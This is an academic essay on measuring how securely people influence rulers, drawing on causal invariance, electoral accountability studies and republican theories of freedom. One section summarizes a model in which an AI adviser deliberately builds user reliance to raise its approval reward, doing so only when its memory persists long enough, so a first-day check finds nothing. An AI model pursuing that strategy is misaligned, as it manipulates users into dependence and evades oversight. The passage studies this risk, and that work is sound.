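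Guidance is still useful, particularly when a cause can backfire. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene but makes some patients with another variant worse. Doctors who want to avoid harm then have reason to restrict the claim to the first group, even though this leaves out some patients whom the treatment would cure. The petition also backfires when the ruler's hostility exceeds about 0.71. Its S then falls below 0, and people would do better to keep quiet about what they want. Knowing that limit would help them if they could tell how hostile their ruler was.

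A causal claim can also become broader because its effect is described more vaguely, as happened with the bungee-jumping claim. "Petitions change what rulers do" is broader than "petitions get people what they want" because it is true of both sympathetic and hostile rulers. But it is useless to the petitioners, since the change may not be the one they wanted. S(d) excludes such claims because it counts only changes in the preferred direction and requires the outcome to stay the same when one ruler replaces another.

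One institution is clearly broader than another if it works under every ruler that the other does and under some others as well. The comparison is hard when their ranges overlap only in part. A tax strike might move a greedy ruler but not a fanatic, while an appeal to scripture might move the fanatic but not the greedy one. Blanchard and colleagues say that such comparisons may be impossible without a way to measure how many circumstances each relation covers and how important those circumstances are.

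Blanchard and colleagues also separate stability from average strength. Two causes may be equally strong on average even though one works everywhere and the other works very well in some groups and not at all in others. For example, in the table, S averages 0.4 both for the keen and averse rulers and for the obliging and indifferent rulers, but influence is stable only across the keen and averse rulers.

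Experiments suggest that people's causal judgements are sensitive to this difference. *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) reports three experiments. In the first, people more readily endorsed a causal claim when the relation behind it was stable, even though its overall strength was the same. The second indicated that this preference didn't come from how widely the claim actually applied, and the third offered evidence that people may see stable relations as better guides to action. Blanchard and colleagues connect this with studies of manipulation, in which people were less inclined to call somebody the cause of a bad outcome if a third party had deliberately controlled that person. The researchers think a likely reason is that the outcome then depended heavily on the third party's intentions.

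These findings make it less likely that only philosophers are interested in invariance. But they are evidence about how people judge causes, so they can't show that a population with stable influence is better off than one with a kind ruler.

### Measuring stability in bits

Stability can also be quantified. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017), in *Comparing Causes*, proposed a way to do this with information theory, following their earlier work with colleagues on causal specificity. Kinney and Lombrozo's later paper, *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, defines stability by how much information about the effect is lost when a description leaves out a background condition. If little is lost, the relation is stable with respect to that condition.

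In symbols, let C be the cause, B the background condition and E the effect. The loss is

L = average of D(P(E) ‖ P(E | do(C, B))) − average of D(P(E) ‖ P(E | do(C))),

where "do" marks an intervention and each average runs over the possible interventions. D(P ‖ Q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures in bits how far one probability distribution lies from another. The first average is how much the effect's probabilities depend on the cause and the background condition together. The second is how much they depend on the cause alone.

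Kinney and Lombrozo tested the idea on 450 adults, using made-up cases such as the Drol, a mushroom that tends to grow bumpy stems in high-mineral soil. In one version, 70% of the mushrooms in such soil had bumpy stems when watered with fresh water. With salty water the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. In low-mineral soil it was 1% with either kind of water. Leaving out the kind of water therefore lost 0, 0.03 or 0.31 bits of information. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary of the findings, among them a short claim that mentioned only the soil and a longer one that added the salty water. Other participants saw versions in which the extra detail concerned the soil itself, and the kind of detail made no significant difference to how they compared the claims. Across all versions, about 36% strictly preferred the short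 claim when it lost no information, and 10% did when it lost the most.

In a second experiment, with 483 adults and separate ratings for the short claim, the share fell from about 39% to 2%. As the short claim lost more information, its ratings didn't change significantly, but ratings rose for the longer claim, which named the condition that made the effect most likely. Participants seem to have rewarded guidance more than they penalized instability. Kinney and Lombrozo acknowledge that some of the pattern might reflect a preference for stronger causes, though this wouldn't explain why people favoured the short claim when the extra detail made no difference.

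L has a serious defect as a measure of secure influence. Let C be what the majority wants, B the ruler's disposition and E what he builds, and suppose that both preferences, and both rulers in each pair, are equally likely. Leaving out the disposition loses about 0.24 bits for the keen and averse rulers. It loses exactly the same amount for the obliging and indifferent rulers, because both pairs have the same four probabilities (0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1) and the averages do not depend on how they are arranged. Yet people keep all their influence when the averse ruler replaces the keen one, and lose it all when the indifferent ruler replaces the obliging one.

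L counts everything the disposition reveals about the outcome, including what has nothing to do with people's wishes. This is reasonable for Kinney and Lombrozo's purpose, because a good summary of the mushroom data should include anything relevant to the stems. But as a measure of influence, L mixes up changes in a(d) with changes in S(d). The formula also gives an infinite loss for the petition if the sympathetic ruler is one of several possible rulers, because he never refuses, so one of the probabilities is 0. Comparing the values of S(d) directly avoids both problems.

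### Cartwright on the word "invariance"

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, thinks Woodward stretches the word "invariance" too far. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, she considers deterministic systems in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes. She finds that the word covers two quite different tests for whether an equation states a genuine causal law.

One test compares a causal system with a version altered by setting a quantity to some value and removing the laws that used to determine it. Cartwright calls an equation invariant if it remains true in the altered system whatever the value. She proves that a true equation is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in this sense for all the variables on its right-hand side, singly and in any combination.

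The other test keeps the laws fixed and varies only the values of the causes. Invariance can't identify causation here, because every true equation stays true as long as the laws stay the same, including one that wrongly treats one effect of a common cause as the cause of another. Cartwright shows that we can instead test for causation by checking whether an equation correctly predicts how much the effect will change when a cause changes. She calls this "correct prediction" and says it isn't a notion of invariance, although she credits Woodward with drawing attention to it.

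Cartwright's objection does little harm to a requirement on influence, because the requirement isn't a test for causation. It starts from the fact that people's preferences affect the outcome under some ruler, and it is met if they would still do so under others. But her distinction does raise the question of whether changing the ruler changes the causal laws or only the value of a variable. In a system of weighted sums, adding the ruler's disposition as one more cause would change the outcome without changing the weight on people's preferences, so S(d) could never vary. To represent the petition, one would need either a different equation for each ruler, with its own weight on preferences, or a single equation in which hostility multiplies preferences. Changing the ruler would change the laws in the first case and only a value in the second. S(d) is the same either way, so the requirement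 doesn't depend on the choice. Cartwright says she doesn't know how to tell whether a real experiment changes the laws or only the values.

The amount of influence can vary across D, as when it falls from 1 to 0.5. The requirement protects a relation that stays invariant across D, which is that people's wishes shift the outcome by at least t.

Cartwright also argues that a causal test needs the right kind of variation, whether or not anybody produced it deliberately. A king's death provides it without an experimenter if he leaves the same army, courts and treasury to a crueller son. But she shows that a false equation can still make correct predictions if some hidden factor happens to change in step with the cause under study. If the son brings his own regiment, the ruler's capacity has changed along with his disposition, and a fall in the people's influence may be due to the regiment.

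## When preferences help choose the controller

A king's son takes the throne whatever people think of him, so it makes sense to measure people's influence under the father and then under the son. When the ruler is elected, people's wishes help decide who governs, and that person's goals then help decide the policy. Holding the ruler's disposition fixed would therefore leave out the influence people have through their choice of ruler.

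Suppose Ada and Bruno are competing for the power to decide what becomes of the barracks. Ada will build a hospital and Bruno will build a casino, whatever anyone asks of them, and the candidate whose plan the majority prefers wins with probability 0.9. Once either is in office, people's preferences don't affect what gets built, so S = 1 − 1 = 0 under Ada and S = 0 − 0 = 0 under Bruno. Someone who tested each of them in office would conclude that people have no influence. But when the election decides who takes office, the probability of a hospital is 0.9 if the majority wants one and 0.1 if it wants a casino, so S = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

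Statisticians would call 0.8 the *total effect* of people's wishes and 0 the *direct effect*, which is the effect that remains when an intermediate variable, here the winner of the election, is held fixed. Both numbers are correct. A direct effect of 0 means that petitioning Ada between elections isn't worthwhile. The direct effect is also the relevant figure when a ruler takes power without the voters' choice, as after the sudden deaths of leaders that some researchers use as natural experiments. But people who can choose between Ada and Bruno have a lot of influence over the barracks, even if neither candidate is willing to listen to them. A requirement designed to exclude reliance on goodwill would be badly flawed if it rejected their election because the candidates lacked goodwill.

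### Varying the candidates instead of the winner

We can solve this problem by imposing dispositions one step earlier. We fix the goals of everyone who might hold office, rather than only those of whoever holds it, and we fix how willing the incumbent is to leave if he loses. We then change what the majority wants and let the election decide who rules. The d in S(d) now stands for a list of dispositions, and D is a set of such lists. For a hereditary king, the list has one entry and nothing changes. The same solution applies wherever people's wishes help form a controller's goals, as when developers train an AI system.

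The incumbent's willingness to leave matters a great deal. Suppose Bruno is in office and, if he loses, refuses to go with probability r. Ada then takes over with probability 0.9(1 − r) if the majority wants the hospital and 0.1(1 − r) if it doesn't, so

S = 0.8(1 − r).

If Bruno always accepts defeat, S is 0.8. If he never does and nobody can remove him, S is 0, because the election result takes effect only if he is willing to leave. The ability of others to remove him protects voters. If courts and police succeed in removing a defeated incumbent 95% of the time, S is still 0.76 when Bruno always refuses. A thorough test would also vary the dispositions of the judges and police officers.

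Even a perfectly enforced election gives people no influence if both candidates favour the hospital. S is then 0, because people get a hospital whichever candidate wins. A majority that wants the hospital may never notice that it has no influence. If each candidate is equally likely to favour either building, independently of the other, they will agree half the time, and people will have no influence in those cases.

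Letting new candidates enter can help if somebody who wants a casino is willing to stand. Entry is then part of the selection process and should be left to operate too. But if a council can strike names off the ballot, its members share control of the outcome and their goals belong on the list. This is true even if the council happens to approve everybody, because, like Pettit's doorkeeper, it could have refused.

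### Selection and sanction

Voters can also influence a politician who wants to keep his job. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) says that one person is accountable to another if it is understood that the first must act on the other's behalf, and the other can reward or punish him for how well he does so. Elections can work as a *sanction*, by threatening to remove politicians who perform poorly. They can also work by *selection*, when voters look for a "good type" who would serve them well even without the threat.

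The two mechanisms fail under different conditions. Suppose staying in office is worth 10 to Bruno, on some scale, and obeying the majority would raise his chance of re-election by 0.3. He will then give up anything worth less than 3 to him. So he will build the hospital when people want it if he values the casino at 2, but not if he values it at 5. The threat also fails if he doesn't care about office, if he can't stand again, or if voters can't tell what he did. Selection can still work in all these cases, as long as the candidates differ and voters can tell them apart beforehand.

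Fearon thought selection was often the better description of what voters do, partly because it is hard for them to commit to punishment. A voter who looks ahead will choose whichever candidate seems likely to do better, so she has no reason to remove a disappointing incumbent if the challenger looks no better. But selection and punishment can also support each other, because a bad type has a reason to perform well if voters treat good performance as a sign of a good type.

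A republican might worry that selection just means finding a kind master. That would be true if voters chose a ruler for life, since after the election they would depend on him not changing. Regular elections reduce the problem by letting people choose again, but a ruler who changes his mind the day after winning can still act on his new views until the next election.

### Whether voters affect policies or elect them

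Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, asked whether competition forces candidates for the US House of Representatives to compromise or whether they simply vote according to their own views. In the first case, a candidate who is likely to win can be partisan, while a weaker one has to move towards the centre. A change in a party's electoral strength should therefore change how its members vote in Congress. In the second case, it should only change who gets elected.

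Comparing strong and weak candidates directly would be misleading, because a Democrat who is safe in Massachusetts probably has different views from one who is struggling in Alabama. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at districts where the Democrat had narrowly won or lost, with between 48% and 52% of the vote. Luck largely decides such races, and the winning party gets the advantage of holding the seat at the next election. Their sample had 915 of these cases from 1946 to 1995. They measured voting records with 0-to-100 scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that gives higher scores to more liberal members.

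A narrow Democratic win raised the score of the district's representative in the *following* Congress by 21.2 points. Part of this increase must come from Democrats winning the next election more often. Holding the seat raised a party's chance of winning the next election by 0.48, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans in comparable districts. Multiplying these figures gives about 22.8 points, which accounts for the whole effect without any candidates changing their positions because they felt safer or more threatened. The result held in every decade and with several other measures of voting. Scores from before the close elections showed no significant gap, which supports the assumption that luck decided the winners.

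This finding makes House members look much like Ada and Bruno, even though one might expect sanctions to work well in the House, where members face election every two years without term limits and their votes are public. But the study doesn't estimate S, because it varied a party's chance of winning, and S requires varying what voters want. It would also miss any pressure that fell equally on strong and weak candidates, and it took the candidates' own views as given. Lee and colleagues point out that primary elections may make each nominee represent the typical voter in their party, so voters may influence the pool of candidates in a way this design can't detect.

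Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and data up to the 2012 election, and got the same results. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but the replication used the same basic design and so has the same limitations.

Research on US governors gives sanctions a larger role. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) compared governors across states that allowed one term, two terms or any number. First-term governors who could run again had won as many elections as first-term governors who couldn't, so a difference between them should reflect the incentive to win re-election. Governors in their last permitted term all lacked that incentive, but those in their second term had already won re-election. A difference between last-term governors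 in their first and second terms should therefore reflect competence, including what they had learned on the job.

Both comparisons showed differences of similar size. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again and under those whom voters had already re-elected. In the mid-twentieth century, governors who couldn't run again taxed and spent more than those who could. Alt and colleagues used their results to explain why this gap later disappeared. Many states had moved from one-term to two-term limits, so more final-term governors had already been re-elected.

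These results are compatible with the House study, because a governor may work harder to keep her job without changing her political views. They also don't show that policy followed public opinion, since some voters want higher spending. Gordon and Huber's study of elected judges, which Alt and colleagues describe, is a closer case. Judges who faced competitive partisan elections gave harsher sentences than judges who faced only a vote on whether to retain them, mainly because their incentives differed and less because different people became judges. So sanctions can change decisions in some offices, even though the direct effect appears to be 0 in the House.

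Theory also suggests that the mix of incentives and selection depends on circumstances. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model voters who watch an incumbent's performance and decide whether to replace him. Some politicians always make an effort, while opportunists may shirk. Good long-run outcomes are always possible in the model. Where conditions favour incentives, opportunists may keep working, though some equilibria involve long-run shirking. Where they don't, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and good outcomes come mainly from selecting politicians who always make an effort. This requires a pool of candidates that includes such politicians.

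### Wishes that follow the ruler

Causation can also run the other way, from the ruler to what people want. Berlin's contented prisoner is a case of *adaptation*, which Berlin refused to count as a way of becoming free. Pettit argues that Berlin should also have rejected *ingratiation*. Suppose a doorkeeper is about to shut a door, and you flatter him until he changes his mind. If freedom requires only open doors, you have made yourself free by flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as freeing yourself by learning to like your cell. In both cases you adjust to somebody else's power and leave that power as it was. He concludes that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper.

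Berlin could reply that the cases differ, because the flatterer can now walk through a door and the prisoner can't. That seems a fair reply if the argument is about the word "freedom", but it is weaker if the argument is about a measure of secure influence. Adaptation doesn't raise S(d), because S(d) depends on what would happen if people wanted something else. Flattery can raise it, but only under rulers who enjoy flattery.

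Flattery and elections both change the disposition of whoever makes the decision, so a repair that lets elections operate must let flattery operate too. The solution is to specify the ruler's character as it is before anyone flatters him. A vain ruler may then give people a high S(d) and an aloof one may give them nothing, so influence gained by flattery fails the requirement if D includes aloof rulers. An enforceable election can pass even if flattery doesn't affect the candidates, provided they offer a choice.

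People who need to please a ruler may also hide what they want. Suppose he likes casinos but grants every petition. A majority that wants a casino asks for one, while a majority that wants a hospital dares to ask for one only a quarter of the time and otherwise asks for a casino. Changing the petition always changes the outcome, so varying petitions would give a sensitivity of 1. But changing what people want from a casino to a hospital raises the probability of a hospital only from 0 to 0.25, so S(d) is 0.25. The measure should therefore vary people's wishes and let them decide what to ask for.

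It also matters when people's wishes change. Suppose a ruler wants a casino and always obeys the majority, but owns the television stations and can use them to persuade a pro-hospital majority to switch 95% of the time. S(d) is 1 if an intervention changes people's wishes after the broadcasts, but 0.05 if it changes them before and the broadcasts then go ahead. The second figure describes who decides much better, so the measure should vary the wishes people have before the ruler starts to influence them. This works even for people who grew up with his broadcasts and may have no earlier wishes to recover, because the intervention only has to give them a different wish and let the ruler respond.

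This rule is too strict about honest persuasion. If the ruler publishes an accurate survey showing that the barracks is unsafe for patients, and people then stop wanting a hospital there, they haven't lost influence. Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, which suggests treating deception differently from honest persuasion. The measure should vary what people would want if they had accurate information, and then let the ruler say whatever he likes to them. Deception would then lower S(d), but the survey wouldn't. Someone other than the ruler would still have to judge which information is accurate.

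## Worst-case influence over every disposition

S(d) gives one figure for each disposition, so comparing two institutions means comparing two lists of figures. The most cautious way to reduce a list to a single score is to take its lowest entry. This is the institution's *worst-case influence*:

W = the minimum of S(d) over all d in D.

Let D contain the sympathetic, self-interested and hostile rulers from the running example. W is then −0.4 for the petition and 0.4 for the binding vote. The petition scored higher under the sympathetic ruler, 1.0 to 0.8, so using the worst case reverses the ranking. An institution meets the requirement at level t exactly when W is at least t, so W is the highest level it can meet.

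The two institutions are level at a hostility of 0.2, so the ranking reverses only if D includes a ruler more hostile than that. Nobody has to estimate how common such rulers are.

### From one world to every world

List states the republican demand in logic instead of numbers. He imagines a society whose members each rank a set of options, and calls every combination of rankings, one per member, a possible world. A constitution turns each combination into a ranking for society as a whole, and society picks x over y if that ranking puts x higher. Member i is free to choose between x and y in a given world if the condition F(i,x,y) holds there:

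If i prefers x to y, society prefers x to y; and if i prefers y to x, society prefers y to x.

Read as a claim about a single world, F requires only that i's wish and the result agree, so Henry satisfies it whenever his master happens to want the same thing. List notes that a stronger reading of "if" also covers worlds in which i's preference changes and everyone else's stays the same. That reading corresponds to S(d) = 1, with one person in place of the majority.

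The next condition requires F to hold in every world possible under the constitution, which List writes as □F(i,x,y). Other people's preferences now vary too, and i must get his way whatever they want. If people may have any rankings at all, this is the condition that the economist Amartya Sen called decisiveness in 1970, under which society's ranking of the two options always follows i's. It makes i a "local dictator" over that pair. Pettit had claimed that republican freedom demands more than Sen's condition, but List replies that it demands exactly as much. List had already found the two formally very similar in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Republican?* (2004).

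□F amounts to W = 1 when the majority replaces i, and W extends the idea to influence that is less than certain. S(d) also allows a wider range of dispositions than List's model, in which other people differ only in how they rank the options. A master who wants whatever Henry wants has no fixed ranking to hold constant while Henry's changes, but S(d) can describe him because d includes his readiness to defer.

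### What a group can secure whatever others do

Game theorists have a similar idea that uses the rules of a game and leaves out the players' preferences. An *effectivity function* lists, for every group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A group can force a set of outcomes if its members have a joint plan that keeps the result inside the set whatever the other players do. Suppose three people choose between a hospital and a casino by majority vote. Any two of them can force either outcome, but one person alone can force neither. If one of them can veto the hospital, and the casino goes ahead by default, he can force the casino by himself, but still not the hospital.

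Here the disposition set contains every way the other players could behave. If W is 1 over this set, and people act the same way whoever rules, they can force either building by doing what they would do if they wanted it. The reverse doesn't hold, because citizens who never use their binding vote have a W of 0 but can still force the hospital.

Few real institutions force anything with certainty, so it is more useful to ask what probability of getting its way a group can guarantee. With the binding vote, people get the building they want with probability 0.7 even under the hostile ruler, assuming that he treats the two options symmetrically. Honest petitions guarantee only 0.3. But people who don't know what their ruler is like could toss a coin to decide which building to ask for, and would then get the one they want half the time under any of the three rulers. No other mixture of honest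 and dishonest petitions guarantees more, because asking honestly more than half the time does worse under the hostile ruler, and asking honestly less than half the time does worse under the sympathetic one. Petitioning therefore can't guarantee people a better chance than they would have if the building were chosen by a coin toss. W is lower, at −0.4, because it is calculated for people who keep petitioning honestly even when the ruler uses their petitions against them.

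### Where Pettit lets probability in

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) respond to critics who accuse republicans of ignoring probability. They argue that no protection can block interference completely, so protection can only make it less likely. They want non-interference to be as probable as possible in each scenario in which a powerful person might be ill disposed, "regardless of the probability of that scenario itself". Pettit took the same position in an earlier working paper, which List quotes, where he wrote that a person's chances of keeping a choice, given what other people want, should be relatively stable across the different things those people might want.

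So Pettit counts the probability of the outcome *given* the ruler's disposition and disregards the probability of the disposition. The minimum of S(d) does the same, because both probabilities in S(d) are conditional on d and taking the minimum requires no probability for d. Suppose a reform of the courts raises the vote's S under the hostile ruler from 0.4 to 0.5. W rises by 0.1 whether one ruler in three is hostile or one in a thousand. If instead a school brought up princes to be gentle, hostile rulers might become much rarer, but W would stay at 0.4.

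W is not quite what Pettit asks for. Raising the vote's S under the self-interested ruler from 0.6 to 0.7 would be an improvement by Lovett and Pettit's standard, which applies to each scenario, but it would leave W unchanged. Stability is also not enough by itself, because an institution with an S of 0.05 under every ruler is perfectly stable. Lovett and Pettit set the required level of influence with Pettit's standard that people should be able to look one another in the eye, judged by the most demanding local criteria. This can serve as a vague threshold for W.

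### The republican paradox

Two people can't both have the kind of freedom □F describes if society must also respect unanimous wishes. List adapts this result from a theorem by Sen and calls it the republican paradox.

Suppose one seat is left at a political party's rally. Greta can take it (g), Otto can take it (o), or it can stay empty (n). Each should be free to choose between going and leaving the seat empty, so Greta is decisive between g and n, and Otto between o and n. Greta despises the party. She most wants the seat to stay empty, but she would rather go herself than expose the impressionable Otto to the speeches, so she ranks the outcomes n, g, o. Otto admires the party and thinks Greta needs the speeches more than he does, so he ranks them g, o, n.

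Respecting Greta's freedom requires society to rank n above g, and respecting Otto's requires it to rank o above n, so society must rank o above g. But both of them prefer g to o, so respecting their unanimous wishes requires society to rank g above o, and no ranking can put each above the other.

The two freedoms can conflict even if they have no option in common. Let i be decisive between x and y, and j between v and w. Suppose i ranks the options w, x, y, v and j ranks them y, v, w, x. Their freedoms put x above y and v above w. Unanimity puts w above x and y above v, so the resulting ranking is circular. List points out that laws promising all these things don't contradict each other as written, because a legislature can declare the conflicting combinations of preferences impermissible. The problem is making the laws effective, since people may have those preferences anyway.

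Settling for less than certainty reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Any ranking that puts g above o can respect Greta's freedom or Otto's, but not both. If society picks its ranking at random, the probabilities of respecting each freedom therefore can't add up to more than 1, so Greta and Otto can't both have a worst-case influence above 0.5. They can both have 0.5 if a coin toss decides whose ranking society adopts.

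List considers several ways out. One is for republicans to give up unanimity. That may be acceptable for the sake of freedom if unanimity matters only for economic efficiency, but it is much harder for a republican to accept if respecting what everybody wants is a basic democratic principle. Another is a society in which the awkward combinations never arise. If Greta cared only about her own evening, not Otto's, there would be no conflict. But List finds it hard to see how any institution could guarantee such tolerance. This solution also looks suspicious for a measure of secure influence, because it removes difficult people from the set of cases, much as one could make Henry secure by assuming that all masters are kind. The remaining option is to weight the combinations by how likely they are, which is incompatible with Pettit's position.

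List draws a more general trade-off from the paradox, between the *scope* of freedom (how many options a person has) and its *robustness* (how well those options survive changes in circumstances). He compares a welfare state with a country that has little public provision but a flourishing culture of charity. The poor may have more options under charity, particularly if public provision discourages people from giving, but they keep those options only while donors stay generous. Liberals can give up some of either scope or robustness, but republicans can adjust only scope because they build robustness into the definition of freedom. List fears that this may leave very few freedoms.

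That fear applies to a constitution that gives separate people, regions or minorities their own guaranteed decisions. The theorem doesn't limit how much one majority can secure against a ruler on a question such as the barracks, because it applies only when at least two parties hold guaranteed freedoms.

### When one disposition decides the score

Suppose the ruler commands an army that could close the courts, and D now includes a fanatic who would use it to do so. If the ruler is that fanatic, the binding vote has no effect.

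| Institution | Sympathetic | Self-interested | Hostile | Fanatical | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| No say at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote now scores 0, the same as having no say, although it gives people considerable influence under three of the four rulers. A republican can reply that this score is right. On this view, the courts were open only because no ruler had wanted to close them, and the remedy is to take the army away from the ruler. This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't help people who can't do that this year and have to decide whether a vote is worth having in the meantime.

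Two systems can tie even without a fanatic. If D includes a pair of candidates who both want the hospital, even a perfectly enforced election scores no higher than a hereditary king who ignores everybody. A referendum on the barracks can score higher because it doesn't depend on the candidates disagreeing.

The obvious way to break such ties is to prefer an institution that does at least as well under every disposition and better under some. The vote then ranks above having no say, and the election ranks above the king. This rule needs no probabilities and fits Lovett and Pettit's demand for protection in each scenario. It can't settle cases where each institution does better under a different disposition.

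Comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on would settle more cases, but the result can depend on how finely someone divides the dispositions. Suppose institution A scores 0.1 and 0.5 under two rulers, while institution B scores 0.3 and 0.1. Their worst scores tie, and A has the better second-worst score. If the first ruler is instead described as two slightly different rulers who produce the same scores, A has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, B has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and B now has the better second-worst score. Splitting a disposition this way never changes W.

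A worse problem would arise if everyone's W were 0 just because other people could always gang up on them. The philosopher Thomas Simpson used this possibility to argue that republican freedom is impossible. Lovett and Pettit reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of them together are strong enough to overpower her, though none is alone. But two neighbours who both wanted to attack her would lack the ability to do so unless each knew what the other wanted and they had an obvious plan for acting on it. In a healthy society, asking a stranger to join in a mugging is also risky. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century dominated a Black customer even if none of them objected to his being there. They could throw him out because each of them knew that the others would help.

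Knowing one another's minds and having a plan are part of the group's capacity, so they stay fixed when dispositions vary. The jogger can therefore be secure even if D includes the worst desires her neighbours could have. This reply is less helpful for officials, because their separate decisions can add up without a plan. Five judges who each dislike what the majority wants can vote to annul it without discussing it, which lowers W for the binding vote unless there is a reason to exclude such a bench from D.

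### An adviser that can only talk

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies a worst-case guarantee to an AI system that can only give advice. People may come to depend on such a system even though they can ignore it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them after finding them usually right, and a year later may be unable to find the way alone.

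In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the adviser's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise makes her own choice. Her reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Her power is the most she can guarantee by her own choices against the most damaging messages the adviser could send, with ε frozen at its current level. Oberman takes the worst messages instead of the likely ones because of the republican idea that an unused power over someone still counts.

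The smallest example has two options, a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Alone, she does the hard task every round. If she follows a fraction ε of the advice, an adviser that always directs her to the easy task reduces her guarantee to 1 − ε per round. More generally, her guarantee never rises as her reliance grows, if the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself. In this example, her sensitivity S falls faster than her guarantee. An adviser that always directs her away from whatever she wants gives S = (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which reaches 0 when she follows half the advice.

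Oberman also defines an index of how much she has lost since the adviser arrived:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit.

*Displacement* is how much past steering has worsened her situation. The *lost guarantee* is how much less she can guarantee with the adviser present than she could attain alone from where she is now. The *benevolence credit* is how much better she does with the adviser's actual messages than with the worst ones.

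Suppose ε is 0.3 and the adviser always recommends the task she would have chosen anyway. She gets the full value of 1 each round but can guarantee only 0.7. The lost guarantee and the credit are both 0.3 and displacement is 0, so the index is 0, as it would be if she had no adviser. Henry also gets the same score under his kind master as he does as a citizen. That is reasonable for a measure of how much worse off someone is in practice, and Oberman says that kindness doesn't restore the guarantee. Telling whether her influence depends on goodwill requires the lost guarantee before the credit is subtracted.

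The adviser can also increase its own capacity by sending messages that raise ε. Oberman assumes that its reward is the user's approval and that people who rely on it approve more readily. Building reliance lowers approval at first and raises it later, so it benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked case, the adviser's best strategy is never to build reliance if its memory resets every 15 rounds, but to build it if the reset comes every 16. In both cases, a check on the first day would find ε at 0 and the guarantee intact.

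An enforced ceiling on ε limits how much of the guarantee is lost, but it does not limit displacement. In another of Oberman's examples, a bad situation is permanent and the adviser always pushes towards it. With ε at a ceiling of 0.05, the chance of still being in the good situation after 50 rounds is about 8%. The model does not include how quickly real users come to rely on advice, or people who use advice to form their own plan. Oberman shows that these people can guarantee at least as much, so the figures may overstate their loss.

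If a controller's capacity includes powers it can give itself at will, freezing ε at its current level understates the adviser's influence. The worst case should then use the reliance the adviser could build up. If every message builds reliance at η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε approaches η/(η + δ), or two thirds, and the guarantee in the two-task example falls to a third. If reliance never fades (δ = 0), the guarantee approaches 0, even for a person who currently ignores all the advice.

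## Influence averaged over likely dispositions

People deciding whether to spend years campaigning for a binding vote may reasonably want to know how likely a hostile ruler is, which worst-case influence ignores. *Distributional influence* gives each disposition a probability and summarizes S(d) under those probabilities.

Suppose the next ruler will be sympathetic with probability 0.90, self-interested with probability 0.08 and hostile with probability 0.02. S is still 1.0, 0.3 and −0.4 for the petition, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the binding vote. Which institution scores higher depends on how one summarizes these values.

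### Averages, thresholds and tails

The simplest summary is the mean, which multiplies each S by its probability and adds up the results. For the petition, this is 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × (−0.4) = 0.916. For the vote, it is 0.776. The petition has the higher mean because it works better under the ruler people will probably get. The mean is a sensible guide for someone who cares about total influence over many reigns. But it lets a good reign offset a bad one, which doesn't help people who live only through the bad one.

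Another measure is the probability that people have enough influence. If "enough" means an S of at least 0.5, the probability is 0.90 with the petition and 0.98 with the vote, so the vote ranks higher. This measure ignores how far S falls short of the threshold, so the petition would still score 0.90 if the hostile ruler always did the opposite of what petitioners asked. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. The two institutions tie at 0.90 for any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8, and beyond that the vote scores 0.

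A lower-tail measure covers only the bad cases but takes into account how bad they are. One example is the mean of S over the worst tenth of the probability. The self-interested and hostile rulers have a combined probability of 0.10, so the petition scores (0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × (−0.4)) / 0.10 = 0.16, and the vote scores 0.56. Banks use the same kind of calculation, called *expected shortfall*, to judge how much they might lose when things go badly. The vote scores higher for every tail smaller than 30%, and the petition scores higher for larger tails, including the 100% tail, which is the ordinary mean.

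### Allowing for wrong probabilities

These three measures take the probabilities as given, but nobody has a long record of rulers drawn at random from a known population, so the figure of 0.02 for a hostile ruler may be little better than a guess. Statisticians face a similar problem when a few wild values get into their data. Huber introduced the *contamination model* in 1964 to deal with it, assuming that the data come from a mixture of the true distribution and another that could be anything (described in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024).

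The same idea works for rulers. Let P be the best guess at the probabilities, and let e be the weight given to the chance that the guess is wrong. The real probabilities are then

(1 − e)P + eQ,

where Q can be any distribution over the disposition set D. The mean of S under this mixture is (1 − e) times the mean under P, plus e times the mean under Q. A cautious person assumes the Q that makes the total lowest. No mean can be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, and Q reaches that value by putting all its probability on the worst ruler. The mean under the worst Q is therefore W, and the measure is

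(1 − e) × mean + e × W.

This equals the mean if e is 0 and worst-case influence if e is 1. For the petition it is 0.916 − 1.316e, and for the vote it is 0.776 − 0.376e. The lines cross at e = 0.14/0.94, or about 0.15. Anyone who gives more than about 15% weight to being wrong about a future ruler's character should prefer the vote, and that is not much doubt about something so hard to predict.

| Measure | Petition | Binding vote |
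|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.776 |
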